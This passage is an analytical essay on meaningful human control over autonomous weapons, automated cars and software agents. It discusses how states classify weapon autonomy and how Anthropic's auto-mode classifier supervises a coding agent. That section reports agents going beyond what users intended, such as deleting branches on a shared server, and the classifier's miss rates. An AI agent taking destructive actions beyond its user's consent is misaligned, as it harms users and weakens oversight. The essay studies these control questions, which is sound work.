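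South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic gun that guards the Korean demilitarised zone, reportedly has a fully autonomous mode. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini used an older sentry gun as their example, the SGR-A1, which reportedly had such a mode too, though it seemed that nobody had activated it. The mission is defensive, as with Iron Dome, but the targets are people. However, the gun does not move, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the zone as a structured setting because civilians should not be there. This combination gives L3, which means the gun may select a person but a human has to approve the attack. Approval is useful even if everyone who enters the zone is an enemy soldier, because a soldier who crosses it may be trying to defect, and a human operator can look for signs of that before approving a shot.

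The British Brimstone missile is the hardest of the four to classify. In one mode, the operator marks out an area, or "kill box", and the missile searches it for a target to hit. The missile can't loiter, so an operator who fires it without being fairly sure that the box contains a target risks wasting it. This counts in favour of treating it as an exception. But the mission is offensive, the targets may have crews, and the operator does not decide which vehicle the missile hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link in the chain of decisions. They call this a borderline case, but would not include it among the possible exceptions.

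Amoroso and Tamburrini reach the opposite conclusion about a similar-looking use, in which an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. They count this as L1 because the operator has chosen the whole group, even though each missile in a sense picks its own target.

They support their caution about the kill box with the missile's history. An earlier Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile, with laser guidance that let a person select the target. This is good evidence that a military user can find such autonomy unacceptable. However, British forces in Afghanistan were fighting among civilians, and the same air force might have accepted the autonomous mode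 against a column of tanks in an empty desert. Under the bridge rules, the desert setting could lower the requirement to L3 but not to L5.

### One rule for every weapon

A single rule for all weapons would be simpler to apply. The most permissive candidate is the "wider loop", which AIV developed in 2015. AIV distinguished the narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, from the wider process in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, and plan the operation. A person who limits the target type, area and duration and then decides to launch is in the wider loop, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. On this view, humans still decide to use force, but they do so earlier. AIV also thought it unrealistic to demand that a commander have perfect awareness of the target area, because people have fought without it since the invention of the catapult.

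Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that control at the planning stage may be enough for deliberate targeting, but not for targets of opportunity. After launch, the state still owes civilians a duty of care, but nobody can act on that duty if the situation changes. This seems right about the Harpy. But they are a little unfair to call the Dutch approach uniform. AIV considered many of the same variables, and held that humans have more control when a weapon's tasks are limited, its surroundings stable and its mission short. The main difference is that if a weapon does badly on these criteria, AIV would expect the commander not to launch it, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to stay involved.

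The Dutch position has since changed. The green party GroenLinks argued in parliament that the government should demand a human at least on the loop. The government replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if people use them responsibly, and that it rejected only fully autonomous ones. This rejection ruled out little, because AIV used the term for weapons that would formulate even the military objective themselves, and it doubted that any state would want them. AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a later report with the same title, called for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and better regulating semi-autonomous ones.

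The foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then backed a ban and wrote that the degree of control required will differ "from situation to situation". They contrasted a missile approaching over the open sea with chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. This contrast resembles a bridge rule's where-properties, but the ministers declined to endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control and did not say how much control either situation requires.

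The other extreme is a ban on all autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. It would outlaw Iron Dome and similar systems such as the American Phalanx and the German MANTIS, although Amoroso and Tamburrini say their lawfulness has gone undisputed. Hoekstra and Ollongren worried that such a ban would also outlaw Goalkeeper and Patriot, which they consider vital to Dutch security. But they also feared that if the definition was too narrow, a ban would have no practical effect.

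A third possibility is to have a human supervise every weapon and be able to veto its attacks. This would suit Iron Dome, but it would let the Korean sentry shoot a surrendering soldier unless the operator noticed in time. As offensive weapons become faster, their supervisors may also be left watching attacks they can't follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when their only role is to override what it has already decided.

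McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* proposes a more flexible standard. The law of war does not explicitly require a specific degree of intervention, but he thinks it implies that people must be able to intervene at least enough to meet the legal obligations they normally have in an operation. This standard adapts to each use without a fixed scale of control levels. But it seems to leave each army to work out what its obligations require, and it would not satisfy someone who believes that respect for human dignity requires more than the law does.

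### Who classifies a borderline case?

Bridge rules depend on phrases such as "sufficiently structured", which two governments could easily interpret differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that each state tell the others which weapons it wants to exempt from the default and why, so that states can jointly classify types of use in advance. A commander would still have to judge whether the situation on the day fits the rule, since a family could drive across a desert that was expected to be free of civilians.

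The properties also vary by degree, whereas the levels are discrete. If an operator shrinks Brimstone's kill box until it contains only one particular line of tanks, at some point an L5 attack becomes an L1 attack, although the missile is unchanged. Amoroso and Tamburrini's test is whether the targeting decisions are reliably traceable to a human. Negotiators would probably have to turn that test into numerical limits, such as a maximum area and a maximum time between launch and impact, and these would be somewhat arbitrary.

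Existing practice may not be a safe guide. Roff and Moyes left open how far it should shape expectations for the future, given that armies already accept limits on human control. In *Meaning-less human control*, Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, and they examine automation in 28 such systems along with well-known failures, including the downing of an Iran Air airliner. They conclude, as Bode (2021) summarises it, that developing and using these systems over decades has gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. If so, few people may have objected to Iron Dome and similar systems because states have become used to too little control, which makes the lack of objections a weak reason to exempt them. The better reason is that these systems are not meant to attack people.

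### A ban under another name

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". If a human must take part in or oversee each individual attack as it happens, no weapon that operates off the loop can qualify. He argues that this standard would also exclude many missile defences and cast doubt on ordinary weapons, such as those that scatter several warheads over an area. He adds that in law an "attack" can mean a larger combined effort, not only a single strike.

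His point about missile defence has less force against Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would allow missile defence at L4, but only if someone can override the system. His main complaint does apply to them, because they exclude L5. But they say so openly, and they exclude a way of using weapons, so an army could still use a Harpy if its manufacturer added a link to a human who chose the target. The more serious question is whether control requires a human after launch.

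Wood thinks people can control a weapon through limits they set beforehand. A drone that carries one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one that switches itself off after an hour can't attack the next day. A weapon's users can also choose when and where to use it, and require several sensors to agree on a target before it fires. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with sensors like Brimstone's that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their vehicles. Borrowing two terms from Sean Welsh, Wood argues that humans must be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

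This is essentially the wider loop with more detailed precautions. It is a fairly good answer for short missions, because little can change between launch and impact, but it is less convincing for a weapon that searches for nine hours. Wood accepts that precautions must probably increase with distance and time, and that responsible use requires narrow limits on both. He therefore disagrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini about fewer weapons than their conclusions suggest. All three would refuse to send a Harpy over a city for a day, but they would disagree about using a Brimstone in a small kill box with no farms nearby.

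They also have different users in mind. Wood assumes that states act in good faith and make a reasonable effort to obey the law. For such states, excluding L5 means giving up some lawful, well-controlled attacks. But a less careful state could describe almost any launch as limited, and outsiders could hardly check which limits its operators had set. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a human had approved each target, unless states had to keep records of every engagement, as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest.

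### A default without agreement

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a human has to choose the target unless states agree on an exception. They call this default "prudential" because it guards against uncertainty about how these weapons will behave. In 2021 they contrasted it with a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and to permit others subject to strict limits. Their default would also cover weapons and uses that nobody had foreseen.

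But states first have to agree on the default, and they have not. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, failed to open negotiations on binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, since decisions require consensus. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

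Experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m. on the last day.

Without a treaty, any use that existing law does not prohibit remains permitted, so disagreement has the opposite effect from the one Amoroso and Tamburrini intended. If a treaty contained their default and required consensus for exceptions, one state could block an exception as easily as one state can now block the treaty. A government that relies on a system like Iron Dome would have good reason not to join until the others had accepted L4 for it. States would therefore have to negotiate the default and the main exceptions together. Amoroso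 and Tamburrini hoped the prospect of exceptions would reduce resistance to the requirement. The 2026 conference did not test this directly, but Russia's objection to any mention of prohibitions suggests that offering exceptions would not have been enough.

The UN expert group had already replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states considered the older phrase too political. The new phrase is compatible with bridge rules, but it does not specify how much control any context requires.

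States that want binding rules could make a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines, though Hoekstra and Ollongren thought it "highly doubtful" that a treaty without the major military powers could be effective. A single state could also adopt the default in its own policy and apply it when it reviews new weapons. Its forces would then have to follow the default while the policy lasted. But the state would have no new legal ground to object when another country used a weapon at L5. Providing such a ground was one of Amoroso and Tamburrini's main reasons for wanting a restrictive default.

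## Can people be in control when no one approves each action?

Wood's idea that people can control a weapon through limits they set beforehand has a more general counterpart in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat control as a property of a whole system of people, institutions and machines, rather than starting from functions reserved for humans. They argue that such a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody acts at the moment of decision.

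They build on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. The process has to respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against the action would have stopped her in a fairly wide range of circumstances. It also has to be her own, which means she accepts that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. An agoraphobic who can't go outside to help someone, even though he knows he should, fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on a process she knew was random.

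Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include the machines through which people act. They call the two resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it is demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It must therefore respond both to the facts that matter morally and to people's reasons for acting on those facts. The test for facts comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to find out whether children are near a target. The system tracks that fact if:

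1. it would report children if they were there; and
2. it would not report children if they were not there.

Both must hold across many possible situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only by tracking the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

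To track reasons, the system must also call off an attack if the commander would do so on learning that children were present. The relevant reasons can belong to the operator, designers, legislators or others in the chain, and they can be bad ones. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under her control, because it does what she wants and she is guilty. They consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for the acceptable use of a system.

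The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who:

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car when it crashes but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so it is not under meaningful human control.

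On this theory, a person doesn't always have to take a "near-time decision" before each attack, although critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro have argued that someone must. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject the view that commanders need only follow existing NATO targeting procedures. A general would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, its resistance to tampering and its operators' training. A procedure that requires this doesn't ensure that she can do it. Although the theory in principle allows some attacks without a near-time decision, they thought in 2018 that a weapon which started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured setting would fail the tracking condition.

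### A scale from steering to law

Tracking does not specify which reasons a system should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. For a car, the nearest reason is the intention to brake or steer left, followed by the driver's plan to get home, then traffic law and the social norms behind it. More distant reasons are usually more complex and take effect through nearer ones, as when a driver carries out her plan to get home by making a series of turns. Only the order matters, so although a vehicle on Mars may obey an instruction to steer around a crater 14 minutes late, that instruction is still the nearest reason for what it does.

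The scale extends a model from traffic psychology, in which a driver plans the trip, chooses manoeuvres and operates the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider that model's standard for control too low. Under it, people could count as in control merely because a car responds to their very general plans, through processes they don't understand. The model also leaves out everyone except the driver.

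To show how engineers might use the scale, they suggest a policy with two rules:

1. respond to a nearer reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one; and
2. respond to the nearest reason that rule 1 allows.

They then imagine two drivers in cars that follow these rules. Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog. The car lets her, until she heads towards a wreck she can't see. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car swerves. John's car is on autopilot when it comes to the same wreck. He doesn't want to stop, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates, but the car disconnects the controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. It does this because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home.

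Lucy seems to gain control, even though the car overrides her manual input. It is harder to say the same of John, because if anyone has gained control of his car, it is the legislature. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't advocate cars like John's, and they leave policymakers to decide which reasons a car should track. But his case shows that a system can respond better to human reasons in general while the person inside it loses control.

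### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the more basic difficulty that the relevant reasons often do not settle what a system should do. Reasons underdetermine a choice if they show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, but many people would still be undecided.

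Kozlovski applies this to an officer whose soldiers have mutinied, perhaps over unpaid wages. Commanders have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions. A program could assign a weight to each consideration and calculate the best response, but the weights would be invented, because deterrence and reconciliation have no common unit. Kozlovski thinks the scale of reasons has the same fault, since it appears to give each reason a value.

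This criticism seems partly mistaken. The scale orders reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour, not by their strength, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio intend only the relative positions to matter. But a simpler version of the objection still holds, because deterrence and reconciliation are about equally distant from the officer's order, so the two rules don't help the officer choose between them.

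Other versions of tracking have similar trouble. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons, those that really count in favour of an action, rather than the reasons people happen to act on. But normative reasons often fail to settle a choice. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four design properties from tracking and tracing. One is that the situations in which a system may morally operate should be defined in advance. That would exclude some hard choices, but the system would still face others.

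Underdetermination also makes tracing more difficult. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons would equally permit giving it to another, and cites the first patient's age. The doctor can check that age is not an improper reason, which Kozlovski thinks may be enough for deciding whether to blame her. But she can't explain to the second patient why age outweighed everything in that patient's favour, because the reasons permitted either choice. And if she merely accepts the recommendation, the choice doesn't express her own value judgement.

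How much this matters depends on what tracking is supposed to achieve. If a system only has to avoid acting against the balance of reasons, it could choose either patient, even at random. That is enough for a car choosing between two reasonable routes, but a patient who does not get the organ may reasonably want a person to take responsibility for the decision.

One of Kozlovski's possible remedies is for systems to detect such cases and refer them to a person. Another draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people can create a reason to choose one of two options by committing themselves to it. Together these remedies suggest an argument for reserving some functions for people even if machines make no mistakes, because a person has to make the commitment when existing reasons don't settle the choice. But if such cases are as common as Kozlovski believes, a system that referred all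 of them would be of limited use. A hospital could instead commit itself in advance, for example by adopting a lottery for these patients, and its managers could answer for that policy.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Nominal human control is not enough under either the theory of tracking and tracing or the division into primary and ancillary obligations. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini extend this concern to software that advises commanders, because it can marginalise people who formally keep the decision.

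Ancillary obligations also correspond closely to tracing, because people need training and suitable design to understand a system and their responsibility for it. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) thinks the bridge rules implicitly approach aspects of both conditions. Amoroso, Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven and others wrote a handbook chapter together, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024), in which they decline to defend any single notion of meaningful human control.

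But the two accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose engineers improve the Brimstone missile so that it reliably distinguishes tanks from other vehicles and stops its attack if civilians approach or a crew surrenders. A well-trained commander, who knows its limits and accepts that she will be held responsible for the result, marks out a large kill box in a desert without knowing which tanks are inside. The missile tracks her reasons, and its effects trace back to her, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to say that it is under meaningful human control. Under the bridge rules it is not, because no person chooses or approves the target.

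Amoroso and Tamburrini might doubt that the missile is so reliable. If it is, the remaining disagreement is about the human role as moral agency enactor. Tracking addresses the machine's errors and tracing addresses responsibility, but neither requires a moral agent to consider the people in a particular tank. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the objection that a machine should never control life and death, however advanced it is, but their two conditions don't include it. The dignity argument therefore gives anyone who accepts it good reason to prefer reserved functions for weapons. Someone who rejects it could regard human approval as one way to achieve tracking and tracing with current machines, and give it up as the machines improve.

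### Automated driving

An automated car makes too many small decisions for anyone to approve each one, and normally none of them is a decision to harm someone. This makes driving a better test of tracking and tracing than weapons. Engineers classify automated cars on a scale from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the system does. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch constantly and be ready to take over.

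The handover problem is that someone who has stopped driving may lack the attention or the time to take over when the automation can't handle a situation. In 2016, the driver of a Tesla Model S died when the car, on autopilot, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Tesla argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings.

In the terms of the weapons ladder, this driver had a veto, since he could have braked at any moment and the car would have responded. His reserved function was intact, but the ancillary obligations were probably not met. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that he may not have been trained for this kind of supervision, may not have known how bad people are at it, and was using a product named "autopilot". They therefore doubt that the system met the tracing condition or that he was fully responsible.

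They also find a failure of tracking. The car responded to the driver's nearest reasons, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, but not to his more distant aim of arriving alive. It could not detect the lorry, or that the driver was in no state to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road after he ignored the warnings. Their remedy is better automation, so a car can come under greater human control while its driver does less. We would overlook this if we judged control only by whether the driver keeps a veto.

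Rules for more automated cars have moved in the same direction. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds after signalling the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. At 110 kilometres per hour, it travels about 300 metres in that time. If a lorry pulls out 100 metres ahead, the car therefore has to respond without relying on the driver.

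If there is no driver, a person elsewhere may still assist. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue normally. If the vehicle loses its connection, it must bring itself to a safe state. The supervisor approves manoeuvres only in the few situations that the vehicle refers to them. A car that mistakes a lorry for open sky won't request help, which is the same weakness that Sparrow identified in weapons that contact a human when they are unsure. Remote assistance therefore can't be the main safeguard against a crash, although it can help a stranded car.

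The law is also changing who answers for the vehicle. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but that person must still be fit to take over on request. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour, and a licensed operator oversees journeys with no responsible person on board.

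This corrects the mismatch that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe, in which the manufacturer understands the car's limits but shifts responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions. It doesn't guarantee tracing, which requires an individual inside the firm, not only the company, to understand what the car can do and accept responsibility for it.

### Software agents and approval prompts

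The number of actions is a similar problem for software agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands and sending data. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Formally, this was a strong reserved function, equivalent to approving each target.

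Claude Code users approved almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and these rates alone don't show that people had stopped reading the prompts.

A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and at one point Anthropic replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated classifier, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and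 had less to lose than real users, so the study probably underestimates how careful people are with their own data. But having less to lose does not easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers' stakes were the same throughout.

Many users had also voluntarily given up the role reserved for them, approving actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some kinds of shell command run without a prompt.

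In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, so far fewer actions wait for a person's approval. Anthropic describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later. A classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It blocks actions that would destroy data, send it to outsiders, weaken security or bypass review of shared systems, unless an exception applies or the user has clearly authorised them. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

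The classifier has to determine whether the user's instructions cover an action, which is a tracking problem. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent starts deleting copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In an early test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the classifier let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It also raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

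Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Still, together with the experiment, these results make it hard to defend approving every command as a safeguard, at least for ordinary users.

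They don't show that people should approve nothing. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some rejections were surely about taste or efficiency, and Anthropic does not report how often users caught a dangerous plan. But the difference suggests that people exercise more judgement when they review a plan. On the scale of reasons, a plan is closer to what the user wants, while a single command may mean little to them.

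Official guidance also favours requiring approval for fewer, more important actions. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and its access to tools and data from the start, and to define significant checkpoints that require human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

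### Limits set in advance

If people can't usefully approve each action, they may still be able to meet a primary obligation by deciding beforehand what a system may do. Amoroso and Tamburrini's own work leaves some room for this. Calvert notes that one policy they considered in 2020 was "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines a weapon to an operational box. The exceptions that states could agree to under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default are also limits that people set in advance.

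Much depends on whether the person responsible has actually set the limits, or at least checked them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. He is supposed to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, so his duty is to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or to rely on others who have inspected it. If he could have checked but didn't, his responsibility for a later accident can be traced to that omission. Designers have a duty not to make the check unreasonably difficult.

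The same reasoning applies to a programmer who leaves an agent working overnight. If she decides which files and accounts it can reach, and understands what could go wrong within those limits, she has exercised control even though she is asleep when it acts. If she accepts the default settings without reading them, Anthropic has set most of those limits for her. The defaults contain more than 20 rules for blocking actions and may well be safer than the limits she would have chosen, but that doesn't mean she set them herself.

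It also matters whether a limit depends on the machine's judgement. An agent that has no password for a company's customer database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands a request. A classifier with a rule against destructive actions has to interpret each action and will sometimes get it wrong. The missing password limits the damage whatever the agent decides, as the single grenade does for Wood's drone. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians could still be under meaningful control on a road that keeps them out. But firm boundaries also prevent useful work. Anthropic describes isolating an agent this way as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability.

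Limits are a more convincing form of human control when someone can undo what the system does within them. A programmer who reviews an agent's edits in the morning can still reject them by restoring the old files. Nobody can undo a data leak or an attack, so where harm would be irreversible, the limits have to be narrow enough that the person setting them can foresee anything the system might do within them and is prepared to answer for it.

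Limits set in advance can therefore meet much of the need for a fail-safe and for accountability. They are less suited to the moral agency role, because a limit describes a class of cases, such as tanks in a certain area, while under the dignity argument someone must consider the particular people affected. Even so, people accept some decisions about individuals that follow from a fixed rule. A speed camera can lead to a fine before anyone has considered the driver's reasons. Most people tolerate this because the penalty is modest and the driver can contest it, but far fewer would accept a prison sentence on the same terms.

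## What must designers provide?

A programmer who limits what an agent can access, an officer who approves a target and a manager who turns down a job applicant all depend on tools that other people built. If those tools don't show users what they need to know, or give them no way to act on it, users can't properly make the decisions that the law reserves for them. Design therefore comes before training among the ancillary obligations, because training can only teach people to use the information and controls that a system has.

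### What a person needs in order to decide

People can't judge a machine's proposal without seeing what it is based on. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this requirement interpretability, meaning that designers must present the machine's data and processing in terms its users understand. One of their suggestions is to fit weapons with sensors that extend a person's own senses, as well as sensors whose software infers what an object is. An operator who sees only a red square marked "radar" gets just the program's conclusion, which leaves her in nearly the same position as the person at the fire button. A camera picture of the same place lets her notice the school next door.

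The operator may also need to know why the program picked this object, a requirement called explainability. Suppose the program recognised the radar by the shape of a lorry that farmers in the area also use. An operator who can see that reason can doubt the identification. Without it, she can't tell which of the program's proposals are weak, so she may have to trust or distrust the whole system.

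Her trust should also depend on where the system is working. Car makers define an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions in which they designed the automation to work. When a system leaves its domain without a warning, its users go on relying on test results that no longer apply. A boundary on a map can trigger a warning regardless of the system's confidence, which avoids Sparrow's objection that we can't trust a poor judge to recognise its own poor judgement. For software, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend checks for "concept drift", a change over time in how the inputs relate to what the system predicts.

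*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) lists time, along with information and awareness of the situation, among the conditions that designers must create. Time is easy to leave out of a specification because no single component provides it. If a car alerts its driver only in the last second before impact, the driver is responsible but has no chance to prevent the crash. Van Diggelen suggests saving people's time by letting the machine do tasks that raise no moral question and having the human take over when one arises. This helps only if the human notices the question, so he also considers software that recognises morally sensitive cases and leaves the decision to a person.

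Someone who has understood the problem in time still needs a control that works. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule for this from research on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and they should have authority only over what they are able to control. Suppose a manager is authorized to overrule a hiring program but sees its scores only after the selection has closed. If something goes wrong, she will be blamed for a mistake she could not have prevented.

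Finally, designers must provide records so that someone can find out afterwards what happened. Designers, managers and users all shape an outcome, and without records each can plausibly blame the others. Records are also the easiest way to discover that a safeguard has stopped working. For example, a log of times and decisions will show that a reviewer accepted 400 recommendations in an hour, which nobody could tell from a signature on each file.

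### When a design fault defeats the reserved function

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a weapon that lacks the first two of these, interpretability and explainability, is incompatible with meaningful human control, however much formal power the operator has. If she can't understand the weapon's proposal, she can't detect the errors that a fail-safe actor should catch, it is unfair to hold her responsible for them, and her approval expresses no judgement about the people at risk. The ancillary failure then prevents her from performing the primary function that the rules still reserve for her.

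In 2019 they thought that deep neural networks, which achieved the best results in classification, were mostly unable to meet either requirement, and that fixing this would take significant breakthroughs in research on explainable AI. Taken literally, their conclusion rules out a weapon that uses such a network to propose targets, even if a human approves every target.

The claim seems a little too strong for explainability, because a design has to explain more when the operator can check less independently. An operator with clear live video of a tank in an empty field can judge the target herself, so it hardly matters how the program found it. If the program picks one radio signal out of thousands, its explanation may be almost all she has to judge by.

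Amoroso and Tamburrini allow one possible exception, for systems that defend an occupied vehicle or building against attacks too sudden or massed for anyone to follow. They propose a special regime in which they would require extra effort on displays but accept that some defensive functions are beyond human limits. The operator would then keep only a veto, which is weakest where design can do least to support it.

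They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating an explanation as a licence for autonomy. Explanations are meant to help an operator choose among proposals, approve one or supervise an attack.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The requirement assumes that people decide better when they have the machine's reasons. Experiments only partly support this. They also show that people can become more accurate just by following a good machine more often, without getting better at noticing when it is wrong, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of control.

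Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Written explanations made participants follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate because the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the two conflict, which might have prompted a closer look, didn't change people's decisions.

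*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style significantly changed accuracy, but neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the overall increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

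*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of an AI's explanations depends heavily on the task. In the first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. In the second study, 80 other people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%, well above the AI itself. People who read the explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

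The likely reason is that a reader can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, but can't easily check a verbal description of a visual pattern. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a reanalysis of two earlier studies, found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because those explanations contained hardly anything people didn't already know. Even on the logic questions, though, people missed more than half of the AI's errors, which would be a poor record for a fail-safe actor.

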